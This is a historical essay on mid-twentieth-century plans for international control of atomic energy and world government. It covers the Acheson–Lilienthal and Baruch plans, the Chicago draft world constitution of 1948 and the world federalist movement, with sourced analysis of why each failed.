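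A bolder conference could follow the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and write a new charter with an easier ratification rule, under which 129 states could found a second organisation among themselves. But North Carolina and Rhode Island, the two American states that stayed out at first, were much weaker than the union, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council include the largest military powers. An organisation without them would have a fairer constitution but be much less able to enforce its decisions.

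### A world authority for atomic energy

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter three weeks before the first atomic test, and many world federalists thought the bomb had made it obsolete. In January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, with inspection to protect states that complied. The commission, made up of the members of the Security Council and Canada, could only make recommendations.

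The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Its State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a policy, and the committee relied on five consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential scientist among them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), completed in March, proposed a world government over a single industry.

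They began by rejecting the two obvious solutions, a treaty banning the bomb and a system of inspection alone. A treaty would rest only on trust. Inspection was difficult because the early steps in making a bomb are the same as those in producing atomic power. If nations ran their own mines and plants, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of activities that were legal in themselves, while every government suspected its rivals. Barnard and colleagues concluded that this rivalry made inspection unworkable as the only means of control.

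Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether:

- An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced material for bombs, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives.
- Nations could do everything else, including most research and some power generation, under licence and with light inspection.
- The Authority's staff would be international, and its own research would help it to recognise new dangers and move the line between safe and dangerous work.

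This would have made violations much easier to identify. Inspectors who found a nation running a uranium mine would not have had to determine its purpose, because any such mine would have been illegal.

The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would have a decisive advantage. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize the plants on its territory, which would openly signal its intentions and give other countries time to prepare. The Authority would have no army, so the plan relied on those countries to respond, alone or together, including by taking over the plants on their own territory.

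The transition was the hardest part politically. Barnard and his colleagues expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years, so the United States would be giving up a temporary advantage. It would share theoretical knowledge first, and would later hand over or close its bomb factories, its laboratory at Los Alamos and its stock of bombs. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it. Most of the remaining schedule was negotiable. The consultants assured their American readers that if the plan collapsed midway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This assurance was meant to win support at home, but it also showed the Soviet Union that it would bear most of the risk.

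### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but set tougher terms.

Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He insisted that "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need twelve months or less, which left no time for a long debate in the Security Council. He was asking the great powers to give up their veto over enforcement, which even Evatt had been prepared to let them keep a year earlier.

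He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system, including the punishments, was working. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it, governments would ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

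| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | World authority | World authority | Nations |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In stages, to be negotiated | Once controls are working | Within three months |
| Response to violations | Other nations act on the warning | Agreed penalties, no veto | National courts, veto kept |

Soviet policy softened somewhat in the autumn. Holloway (2020), in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, traced the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would operate within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

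Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. In the last days of December, the commission adopted a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan because it next had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Discussion continued into 1948, but *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, treats the plan as having failed by early 1947.

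### Why the plan failed

The United States wanted inspection before disarmament, the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and each plan put the risk on the other side. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants early. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and a list of targets. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some. The United States would keep its factories and expertise but lose its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

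Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued the Soviet case from inside the American government. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the imbalance predated his involvement, because the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first job. An American plan from December 1945 had been more flexible, allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

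Better sequencing might have narrowed the gap, but the deeper difficulty was that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to attack the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have satisfied one side without seeming a mortal danger to the other.

Much of the public argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all objected to Baruch's position because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted for it. Baruch had insisted on his position so publicly that he found it hard to compromise.

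The Soviet Union had a more practical reason to keep the veto. The United States and its allies had a majority in the UN, and the Soviet adviser who had urged a more active policy expected the Americans to control any international authority in practice. Moscow saw the veto as protection against such a body's everyday decisions as well as against punishment.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is a stronger explanation. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he was hostile to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection deserves some caution, but it fits what Stalin did at the time. Holloway finds that the cables show careful attention to the negotiations but no sign that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible, or even desirable.

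The remaining explanation is that the Americans were not serious about the plan either. This fits the people who took the plan over much better than it fits Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, who by all accounts believed in it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and continued mainly for propaganda, while Baruch preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. Many officials also saw little urgency because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. In July, while the commission was meeting, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

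Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. That is convincing for Soviet determination and American reluctance, which also reinforced each other. In the same recollection, Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Their conclusion is less convincing for the veto, since dropping Baruch's demand would have left every other disagreement in place. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that this is a single case and that the Soviet side of it is poorly documented. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945.

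A few people wanted to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. But the American public was tired of war, and the government knew little about the Soviet programme. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American programme, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

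## The Chicago draft of a world constitution, 1948

A committee of professors at the University of Chicago thought the Baruch Plan, which would have placed one industry under world control, did far too little. Between November 1945 and July 1947 they wrote a constitution for a world republic with its own president, courts, taxes and army. The university's press published it in March 1948 as the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948). Its rules on who would command the republic's armed forces are unusually detailed.

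### How the Committee began

Scientists at the University of Chicago had run the first nuclear reactor, under the university's football field, in December 1942. On 12 August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, argued on the radio for world institutions stronger than the new United Nations. A month later two of his professors, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese and Richard McKeon, wrote to him with a plan. Borgese, of the humanities faculty, had left Italy in 1931 after refusing to take the Fascist oath. McKeon was a philosopher and dean. *Philosophy in Action* (Bravo 2009), a thesis based on the archive of the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, reprints their letter.

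Borgese and McKeon noted that no expert expected other countries to need more than five years to build an atomic bomb. They thought it naive to rely on keeping the secret, and equally naive to hope that sharing it would appease the world. Senator Connally had suggested a middle way, in which the United States would keep the secret but lend a bombing squadron to the Security Council. Borgese and McKeon called this "American world domination in gossamery international disguise". They believed that only a world government would work, and they did not expect diplomats, who worked within national routines, to design one. They asked for at most $200,000 and one year. Hutchins agreed and provided university funds.

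The Committee to Frame a World Constitution had thirteen long-term members, with Hutchins as president, McKeon as chairman and Borgese as secretary. The others included the philosopher Mortimer Adler, the Canadian economist Harold Innis, the anthropologist Robert Redfield, the current or former law deans Wilber Katz and James Landis, and Rexford Tugwell, a New Deal official who had just been governor of Puerto Rico. Three more, including the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, joined at the start but soon withdrew.

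The drafting committee had unusually few constraints because it had no authority. No government had convened it or instructed its members, and no legislature was waiting to vote on its work. Borgese and McKeon wanted a text that both Americans and Russians could accept, but every member came from a North American university and none could speak for the Soviet side. Rene Wadlow notes in an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that the members were also all men.

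### Why McKeon did not sign

The Committee met thirteen times, in New York and Chicago. At its second meeting, in December 1945, Adler and McKeon presented a report on the possible forms of world organisation, from a simple alliance to a unitary state. They thought the most likely path was a gradual change from a partial league to a full federal union. The members had agreed to settle general principles before drafting anything, but Borgese then produced a complete constitution of 41 articles he had written on his own. The argument that followed was so heated that the meeting broke up early.

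By May 1946 five members had written drafts or sketches. In January 1947 Borgese and Adler merged their ideas into a compromise text, Constitution 113. The Committee revised it twice before approving Constitution 144 in July. Bravo traces this final version to the draft Borgese had presented without warning at the second meeting.

McKeon, who did not attend the last meeting, had objected to most of it:

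- **Regions.** The majority divided the world into nine regions. He thought the divisions arbitrary and wanted nations to combine or split up voluntarily.
- **Elections.** Under the majority's plan, people would vote only for delegates to a convention, which would choose the main officeholders. He wanted a legislature of two houses, both directly elected.
- **The executive.** He expected a strong president to end in deadlock with the legislature or in tyranny, and proposed a group of ministers whom the legislature could dismiss.
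- **Weapons.** He favoured reducing national forces, but thought no prudent leader would hand over everything at once.
- **Natural law.** The draft appealed to a universal moral law. McKeon denied that there was any such thing and expected the reference to divide people whose cooperation the constitution needed.

In August 1947 Borgese asked McKeon to sign the draft. Borgese argued that relations between the powers had worsened so much that a compromise was less realistic than a year before, and a radical plan less utopian. McKeon offered to sign if this meant only that the text was the best the Committee could agree on. Borgese replied that such a signature would weaken all the others, and that the Committee would go on without him. Landis also refused to sign, which left eleven signatures.

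McKeon's plan was probably easier for governments to accept, but by less than it appears. It too would have let the federation take command of all atomic weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had just failed to agree on that.

### The case for a powerful government

Much of the dispute was about whether a world government should do more than prevent war. In *The Making of World Government*, a radio discussion in November 1946, Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (1946) rejected a government limited to that task. Adler said it might come into being but would not last, because peace depends on justice. Borgese thought it would be a police state without justice or law.

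Borgese's better argument was that other nations would see a ban on atomic weapons as free insurance for America. Americans feared only atomic bombs, he said, because they thought themselves safe from everything else, but most of mankind was exposed to ordinary war as well. Other nations would therefore want security from all war, and economic and political rights in return for giving up their own weapons.

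Tugwell went further and suggested that a world government with broad powers would be easier to get than a limited one, since it was what people wanted most. He conceded that vested interests would oppose it, but claimed they would oppose a limited government just as much. This seems wrong. A government that controlled only weapons would have alarmed generals and nationalists. The Chicago republic would also have collected taxes, issued money, regulated trade, approved every country's immigration laws and bought out any transnational monopoly at a price fixed by law. Each of these powers would have given someone else a reason to resist. The broader programme might well have attracted poor countries, but they did not have the weapons that the republic needed to control.

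### How the republic would work

The constitution would have bound individuals directly, and states would have kept only the powers it did not transfer. Its main institutions were as follows:

- **The Federal Convention** would consist of elected delegates, one for each million people. It would meet for thirty days every three years, mainly to elect other officials.
- **The Council** of 99 members would make the laws. It would sit for three years.
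- **The President** would serve a single term of six years and could propose and veto laws. No two successive presidents could come from the same region.
- **The Grand Tribunal** of sixty justices, divided into five benches, would decide cases. A Supreme Court of seven would review its decisions.
- **The Tribune of the People** would speak for minorities and defend individual rights before the courts.
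- **The Chamber of Guardians** would control the armed forces.

Nations as such would have had very little power. A House of Nationalities and States was to protect local autonomy, and a "Syndical Senate" was to represent trade unions and other occupational groups, but both would only advise, mediate or prepare proposals.

The President would have been much more powerful than one would expect from the separate institutions. He would appoint the sixty justices of the Tribunal, preside over them as Chief Justice, and chair the Supreme Court and the Guardians. The Council could reject one of his nominees only by a two-thirds vote, or 66 members, and he could overrule it with the support of two thirds of the sitting justices. Since twelve justices would retire every three years, a President would normally appoint 24 during his term, each for fifteen years. To override his veto of a law, the Council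 would need a two-thirds vote and the agreement of a majority of the Tribunal.

Hutchins and his colleagues saw some of the danger. The President could not judge his own impeachment or a dispute between himself and the Council. The first President would appoint the entire first Tribunal, so they also denied him the right to overrule the Council on nominees and did not require the Council to seek the justices' support against his vetoes. These restrictions would not have applied to later presidents.

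The Tribune's office was more original. The Convention would elect the Tribune by secret ballot, and the candidate who came second would win, so that the office would go to someone outside the majority. The Tribune could appear before the Grand Tribunal and compel the Supreme Court to review a decision, but could not vote in either. However, a majority could still win the office by splitting its votes. If 60 per cent of the delegates belonged to one camp and 40 per cent to another, the larger camp could give its candidate 35 per cent of the vote and scatter the rest among others. Its candidate would then finish second, behind the minority's, and become Tribune.

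### One delegate per million

States were to have delegates in the Convention in proportion to their population, with adjustments for small states. A state with between 100,000 and a million people would have one delegate, and a smaller one would vote with its nearest neighbour. According to Bravo, McKeon dismissed such rules as "fanciful mathematics". The rules would have produced an assembly of about 2,400 members in 1948, and more than 8,200 with the United Nations' 2025 population estimate of 8.23 billion.

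| Country | Delegates today | Share of the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 17.8% |
| China | 1,416 | 17.2% |
| United States | 347 | 4.2% |
| Indonesia | 286 | 3.5% |
| Pakistan | 255 | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | 238 | 2.9% |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.6% |
| Russia | 144 | 1.7% |

The Council instead represented regions equally, whatever their population. Each of the nine regions would fill nine seats, making 81, and the Convention would elect another 18 members from anywhere. India formed a region by itself, with the option for Pakistan to join. With today's populations, India alone would have one regional seat for every 163 million people, and the region of China, Japan and Korea would have one for every 180 million. If Russia formed its region alone, it would have one for every 16 million, or about ten times as much representation per person as India. If all the other former Soviet republics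 joined Russia, the ratio would still be about five to one.

If today's countries are roughly grouped into the draft's regions, the five least populous regions have a little under a third of the world's people but 45 of the 81 regional seats. This imbalance was partly deliberate. According to the transcripts Bravo read, Borgese wanted the seats weighted because he feared that larger populations would otherwise overwhelm Anglo-American influence.

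The method of election would have softened the effect of the regional rule by giving the larger populations a say in who filled every region's seats. Delegates from each region would nominate 27 candidates from that region, and the whole Convention would then choose nine of them by proportional vote. India and China together would have 35 per cent of the delegates. If they voted together, they could choose about three of the nine members from every region, including Europe and the United States, but only from that region's nominees. They could also choose about six of the other 18 Council members.

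That 35 per cent would matter even more for constitutional amendments. An amendment needed two thirds of the Council, two thirds of the Grand Tribunal and finally two thirds of the Convention, with no ratification by states. No single country could block one, whereas each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto changes to the UN Charter. But India and China together could block an amendment if their delegates voted as a bloc. The drafters wanted delegates to vote as individuals, which would make such a bloc less likely but could not rule it out.

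### The Chamber of Guardians

Articles 35 to 41 concern who would use force against a violator, a problem the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had left to other nations. The republic would have its own armed forces, and only a Chamber of seven voting Guardians would have "control and use" of them. One Guardian would be the President, as "Protector of the Peace". The Council and the Grand Tribunal would jointly elect the other six to three-year terms from among the Council's members. A former president would attend without a vote. Serving officers could not be Guardians, and no more than two of the seven could come from the same region.

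States would keep militias for domestic use. The Guardians would limit the militias' size and, more unusually, their technology, with advice from a general staff and an Institute of Technology that they appointed. Only the world government could have forces or manufacture weapons above those limits. Limiting technology was a sensible response to the atomic bomb, because limits on the number of soldiers would mean little if one country had a much better weapon. It would also have let seven people decide which military inventions to ban in every country, and revise the list whenever a new weapon appeared.

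The elected Council would have had little control over these decisions. It could question the Guardians about general policy but could not vote on it, except on matters connected with an emergency. The Guardians' technical and strategic decisions were final, and the Guardians could keep them secret. The Council's main means of control was the Guardians' budget, which it would vote on every three years. In an emergency the Guardians could spend more and account for it afterwards, but if the Council then refused its approval, those responsible could face impeachment and prosecution.

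Some secrecy was unavoidable, since a force that published its plans would be easy to defeat. But secrecy also weakened the Council's other powers, because the Council would have to judge a budget or a claim of emergency on information the Guardians chose to give it.

Only the Guardians could propose a state of emergency. The Council and the Grand Tribunal would each have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, or 66 Council members and 40 justices. During the emergency, the government could suspend freedom of speech, the press, assembly and travel, as well as citizens' political privileges. It could not suspend the bans on slavery, unfair trial and racial discrimination. The Guardians could also propose extraordinary powers for the President, who was their chairman, subject to the same two-thirds votes.

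An emergency lapsed after six months unless the two bodies renewed it, which they could do as often as they liked. This default favoured liberty and was the best feature of the scheme, since 34 Council members or 21 justices could end an emergency by refusing to renew it. Ending one early was much harder. Simple majorities were enough if the Guardians proposed it, but if the Guardians delayed, it took three quarters of both bodies, or 75 Council members and 45 justices.

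The rule on sedition was more dangerous. A Guardian would lose his seat if rebellion broke out in his nation or region, or if a majority of the Chamber expected one imminently, unless the other Guardians unanimously decided to keep him. Four members could remove a colleague by predicting a rebellion there. The Council and Tribunal would elect a replacement, but the region would have lost its Guardian while the Chamber was considering whether to send in troops.

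### Who would found the republic?

The preamble gives both the people and their governments a role in founding the republic. The people of the earth have agreed on the need for peace and justice, but "the governments of the nations" decide to join in one government and surrender their arms to it. Article 3 then places sovereignty in the people of the world. The draft uneasily combined Sieyès's theory with an ordinary treaty because the drafters needed both the people's right to found the republic and the governments' armies.

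Tugwell had said on the radio that a world government must come from a convention of the world's people, because UN delegates had no power to change their countries' constitutions. Yet the draft relied on existing institutions to get started. The UN General Assembly would decide which international organisations could nominate candidates for the 18 additional Council seats at the first election. Convention delegates would normally vote as individuals, but exceptions in Articles 46 and 47 let them vote as national or other groups. These exceptions were probably meant for the founding period, since the drafters put them in square brackets, as they did with their other transitional rules.

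The draft also barred early changes to its nine regions and their seats. The first session for amending the constitution would follow the third Convention, six years after the first, and could not consider such changes. The next session would come nine years later, so the countries that joined at the start would have had to accept Borgese's regions for at least fifteen years.

None of this gave the United States or the Soviet Union a reason to disarm. Borgese admitted in 1946 that there was "not much immediate chance" of adoption. He hoped a good text would influence events, as the Atlantic Charter, the Allies' 1941 statement of war aims, had done. He also hoped it might be useful to the survivors if another war came. Tugwell thought the smaller countries might exert pressure and would follow if America led.

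### Niebuhr's objection

The best-known criticism came from Niebuhr, a former member, in his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued that people do not create governments by decree, though a tyrant can impose one, and that a government has only a limited ability to hold a community together. In his view, most people obey the law because they already feel part of a community and regard its laws as more or less just. He thought the police could deal with the exceptions, but that neither they nor a constitution could produce the loyalty on which government depends.

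Niebuhr rejected the American founding as a counterexample because the framers of 1787, who promised "a more perfect union", already had a union to improve. He acknowledged that trade, fear of atomic war and some sense of common obligation connected the peoples of the world, but judged these ties much too weak to support a government. In a later book, which Bravo summarises, he added that human faults reappear in the governments people set up, so a world power would obstruct the growth of real communities.

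Members of the Committee had already given several answers to this kind of objection. On the radio in 1946, Borgese argued that a world community existed in embryo. He said that practically every government, including the Soviet one, now used the language of democracy, and that even if this was lip service, a common language presupposed some common belief. This is not very convincing, because a year earlier the Soviet official Ivan Maisky had told the Western allies that his government meant something quite different by "democracy", and that the confusion was causing friction between them.

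Another answer was that institutions can create the community they need. In their letter to Hutchins, Borgese and McKeon called America "a child of the mind", the product of conscious design. Adler conceded that people did not yet treat one another as political equals but insisted that a world government could change this. Governments do sometimes have such effects, through schools, courts and a common citizenship. But this takes time, and the republic would have had to control the great powers' weapons from the beginning.

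Adler and colleagues also relied on Borgese's slogan, "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible." The conclusion does not follow, since a patient may need a medicine that nobody has invented. Necessity is at most a reason to keep trying.

McKeon gave the best reply to Niebuhr, though it also counted against the Committee's draft. In a lecture at Princeton in October 1946, he argued that nations should build political institutions before trying to create an economic or moral community. He thought people can agree on particular actions "when they have not agreed about theories or creeds". The arms treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union later signed partly support him, since neither side had to adopt the other's philosophy. But both governments kept their armies and could withdraw, so the treaties did not show that rivals could live under a common government.

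Niebuhr's objection is strongest against the Chamber of Guardians. Its soldiers would have come from nations that might one day be its targets, and their obedience would have depended on a loyalty to the republic that did not yet exist. The rule for removing Guardians suggests that the drafters expected whole regions to rebel. Niebuhr's argument is weaker as a general rule, because he does not say how much community a government needs, and governments have survived in some deeply divided countries. It also applies less to a body with one narrow task.

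### Peoples "immature for self-government"

In 1948 European empires still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia. Article 1 of the draft gave the world government the administration of territories that "may still be immature for self-government", and the right to declare when they were ready. The declaration of duties distinguished a citizen from a "ward and pupil of the World Commonwealth". The draft set no test of maturity and no deadline, and it did not let the people of these territories decide when they were ready.

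In some respects this would have been an improvement on empire. A colonial power has an interest in finding its subjects unready, and the draft would have given the decision to a government in which Africa, India and Latin America had as many regional Council seats as Europe. The draft would also have banned racial discrimination, guaranteed every state equal access to raw materials, and required the federal treasury to help poor countries pay for six years of free schooling. The Tribune could have taken up the complaints of a people under the republic's rule.

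Yet the drafters treated self-government as something that peoples had to earn from others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereignty belonged to all the people of the world. They also gave some peoples more choice than others over which region to join. Britain could choose between the European and American regions, and white-ruled South Africa could decide whether to belong to the African one. English-, French- and Afrikaans-speaking communities overseas could attach themselves to Europe. Most other peoples had to accept the region the drafters assigned them, though a few, such as the people of Pakistan, had a choice.

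This part of the draft soon became outdated, as most of the remaining colonies gained independence over the next three decades without passing any test of maturity. Their governments would have been unlikely to accept such a test from a document written by eleven men at North American universities.

### Reception and the missing second draft

*Time* reported the draft's publication with an anecdote about the aviator Charles Lindbergh, a former isolationist. Two years earlier, he had telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was, and Hutchins told him to call back in about two years because his committee was working on it. The *Saturday Review of Literature* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted the draft, and according to Bravo more than a million copies eventually circulated in forty languages.

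The draft had almost no effect on governments. The American and Soviet press both attacked it, and the United Nations, which the Committee had hoped would act on it, never seriously considered it. Some critics, such as the jurist Hans Kelsen, also wanted a world state to preserve peace. Legal History Blog's *Rosenboim on Kelsen and the Chicago World Constitution Draft* (2025) reports that the historian Or Rosenboim treats Kelsen's critique of the draft as an important source for his ideas. In October 1955, The Harvard Crimson (1955) introduced the draft as "another blueprint for a world government".

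The Committee called its draft preliminary and meant to improve it, but it never produced a second draft, according to Wadlow's article for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. In 1946 it planned an advisory council of about fifty people to criticise the text. Borgese, in his letter asking McKeon to sign, promised plenty of chances to correct it later. The Committee discussed the draft for several years in its monthly journal, *Common Cause*, which Elisabeth Mann Borgese edited.

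The immediate reason the Committee ended was that it lost its support at the university. According to SNAC's archival record *Committee to Frame a World Constitution*, Hutchins left for the Ford Foundation in 1951, the university's press stopped paying for the journal after its June issue, and the Committee dissolved that month. It had depended on Hutchins's support as chancellor from the beginning. The Cold War had also removed what little chance there was that the American or Soviet government would view a revised text more favourably.

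The Committee would have needed a reason to write a second draft, as well as money. Delegates at Philadelphia and Bonn changed their texts because other people could reject them. The Committee had no government or movement ready to bargain over particular clauses, and it had already parted with its most persistent internal critic, so the drafters had little basis for deciding which of their choices to give up.

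Borgese defended the draft in his 1953 book, *Foundations of the World Republic*, which included the constitution as an appendix. In 1965 a research centre that Hutchins had founded republished the draft in *A Constitution for the World* (Mann Borgese, Hooker and colleagues, 1965), with essays on the world presidency, the Tribune and other problems it had raised. Wadlow credits the Committee with foreseeing the importance of regional organisations and private associations in world politics. Both have become more important since 1948, but they developed alongside national governments, which kept their armies.

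## World federalists and the conventions they called themselves, 1947–1991

By the time the Chicago draft appeared in 1948, campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic were demanding a world government. Most wanted to persuade existing governments to create one. A minority thought governments would never agree to limit their own power and tried to found a world government without them. Between 1950 and 1991 this minority held five conventions, one of which adopted a constitution that its supporters still promote.

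### Three routes to world government

Much of the movement grew out of *Union Now*, a book by the American journalist Clarence Streit that proposed a federal union of the North Atlantic democracies. The book had gone through 17 editions by 1940, according to *One Worlders* (Wofford, 1955). After Hiroshima, many federalists decided that a union of democracies was too small, because a federation without the Soviet Union could not stop it from building atomic bombs.

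In August 1947 about fifty organisations from 24 countries met at Montreux in Switzerland, at the congress of the World Movement for World Federal Government. They wanted world law that applied directly to individuals, and armed forces to uphold it. Federalists had three main ideas about how to achieve this:

- **Amending the UN Charter.** Campaigners would press governments to call a review conference under Article 109 and turn the United Nations into a federation.
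- **Working through parliaments.** Members of national legislatures would introduce federalist resolutions themselves and coordinate them across borders.
- **A peoples' convention.** Voters would elect delegates directly, through official polling stations where possible, and the delegates would write a world constitution.

The Montreux congress endorsed both reform of the UN Charter and an unofficial constituent assembly, to meet by 1950. The assembly always had fewer supporters than Charter reform. *The Politics of World Federation* (Baratta 2004), a sympathetic history of the movement, reports that even most of the assembly's advocates saw it mainly as a way to educate the public and push officials towards reforming the UN. Others intended it to found a new authority.

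By 1950 the World Movement had 73 member organisations in 22 countries and about 151,000 individual members, nearly a third of them American.

### Support in the United States

In February 1947 five American groups met at Asheville, North Carolina, and merged to form the United World Federalists, according to the local newspaper Mountain Xpress. The organisation's full name was "United World Federalists for World Government with Limited Powers Adequate to Prevent War", a much narrower aim than the Chicago committee's. Its first president was Cord Meyer, a former marine who had lost an eye on Guam.

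The organisation grew quickly. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, puts its membership at about 18,000 at the merger and 45,000 in 1949, when it had 720 local chapters. Public opinion also seemed favourable. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 per cent of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force, and 24 per cent were opposed. By 1948 a North Carolina lawyer, Robert Lee Humber, had persuaded sixteen state legislatures to pass resolutions in favour of world federation. That autumn Connecticut's voters backed the idea in a referendum by 130,548 to 11,467.

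The movement had its greatest success in Congress in 1949, when 111 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, sponsored a resolution declaring that American foreign policy should aim to develop the UN into a "world federation". Yoder counts 22 sponsors of the Senate version. The sponsors made up about a quarter of each chamber. Committees held hearings on federalist proposals in 1948, 1949 and 1950, but Congress never adopted the policy.

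These figures probably overstate how much support a real constitution would have had. The 142,000 people who answered the question in Connecticut were about a sixth of those who voted for president there on the same day. The polls and resolutions also covered only a general principle and didn't specify how many votes each country would have. Under the Chicago draft, Americans would have elected about 6 per cent of the delegates to the world convention, and it is hard to imagine nine in ten Connecticut voters approving that.

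### The Geneva convention, 1950

Henry Usborne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, led the campaign for a peoples' convention. He proposed that unofficial elections choose one delegate for every million people, and that the delegates meet in Geneva in 1950. His precedent was Britain's Peace Ballot of 1935, an unofficial poll on the League of Nations in which about 11 million people took part. The Harvard Crimson's *M.P.'s Plan for World Constitution Receives Airing Here in September* announced his plans for an American speaking tour to promote the convention.

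Fyke Farmer, a Nashville lawyer, worked out how Americans could take part. His pamphlet, *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, includes a model bill for state legislatures to pass. The United States would have 131 delegates, three from Tennessee. Anyone with 500 signatures could stand, except members of Congress and federal officials, whom Farmer considered too closely tied to government policy. Delegates would earn a senator's salary. To help pay for the assembly, the organisers would sell bonds redeemable in the future world government's currency.

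Farmer's justification was close to that of Sieyès. He argued that only the people could grant powers over war and peace, and that diplomats represented "governments trying to keep themselves in power". His plan bypassed the foreign ministries but needed other parts of government at almost every step. State legislatures would have to order the elections and pay for them, governors would certify the winners, and Congress would call a convention to ratify the finished constitution.

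Tennessee did send delegates to Geneva, though Wofford counted only two. The convention opened on 30 December 1950 and lasted a week. Its sponsors included Albert Einstein, Thomas Mann and Albert Camus. Accounts of the meeting often say that 500 people from 45 countries attended, but this figure comes from a Nashville newspaper article published almost five weeks before the convention, so it cannot be a count of those who came. Wofford, writing less than five years later, recalled that attendance was so poor that the public largely ignored the event.

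A full assembly would have had about 2,500 delegates, since the world then had about 2.5 billion people. There is little evidence that the delegates at Geneva represented any voters, apart from the two from Tennessee. They did not produce a constitution. They hoped to convene the full assembly later, and a continuation committee carried on the work.

Baratta blames the Korean War, which broke out in June 1950, for the failure of Usborne's campaign. The war must have hurt the campaign, especially in Europe, where ballots were planned for that summer, but it cannot explain why so few Americans came. Farmer's timetable required most state legislatures to act in early 1949 and voters to choose delegates in May 1950, so the American part of the plan had largely failed before the war began.

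### Why the movement shrank

The United World Federalists still had about 40,000 members in 1951, not far below their peak. By 1956 they had about 17,000, and their annual income had fallen from over $180,000 to about $65,000. State legislatures withdrew their earlier resolutions one after another. In 1952 a Senate committee approved a ban on funding for any organisation that promoted world government, a measure aimed mainly at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

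Yoder attributes the decline to McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, and to the federalists' timid response. At a Senate hearing in 1950, patriotic societies and veterans' groups called the organisation subversive. Its leaders replied by stressing their anti-communism instead of defending a world government that included communists. In 1951 they accepted a partial federation if the Soviet Union refused to join, although they had originally rejected any plan to exclude it. In Yoder's view, the organisation abandoned its purpose to survive. Meyer left in 1951 to work for the CIA.

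The timing fits this explanation better than the Korean War alone, since most members left after the war's first year. It is much less clear that a bolder defence would have worked, because Farmer and the other Geneva organisers had not moderated their message and attracted far fewer people than Meyer did.

Soviet hostility was a more basic obstacle. Moscow had never supported world federation, and its radio station called Meyer the "fig leaf of American imperialism". The federalists' main argument was that only a government including both superpowers could prevent atomic war. Once it was obvious that the Soviet Union would not join, the federalists could either keep a plan with no prospect of success or turn it into something like an anti-Soviet alliance, which NATO already provided. Yoder concedes that nobody can know how the Soviet Union would have responded to a different American policy.

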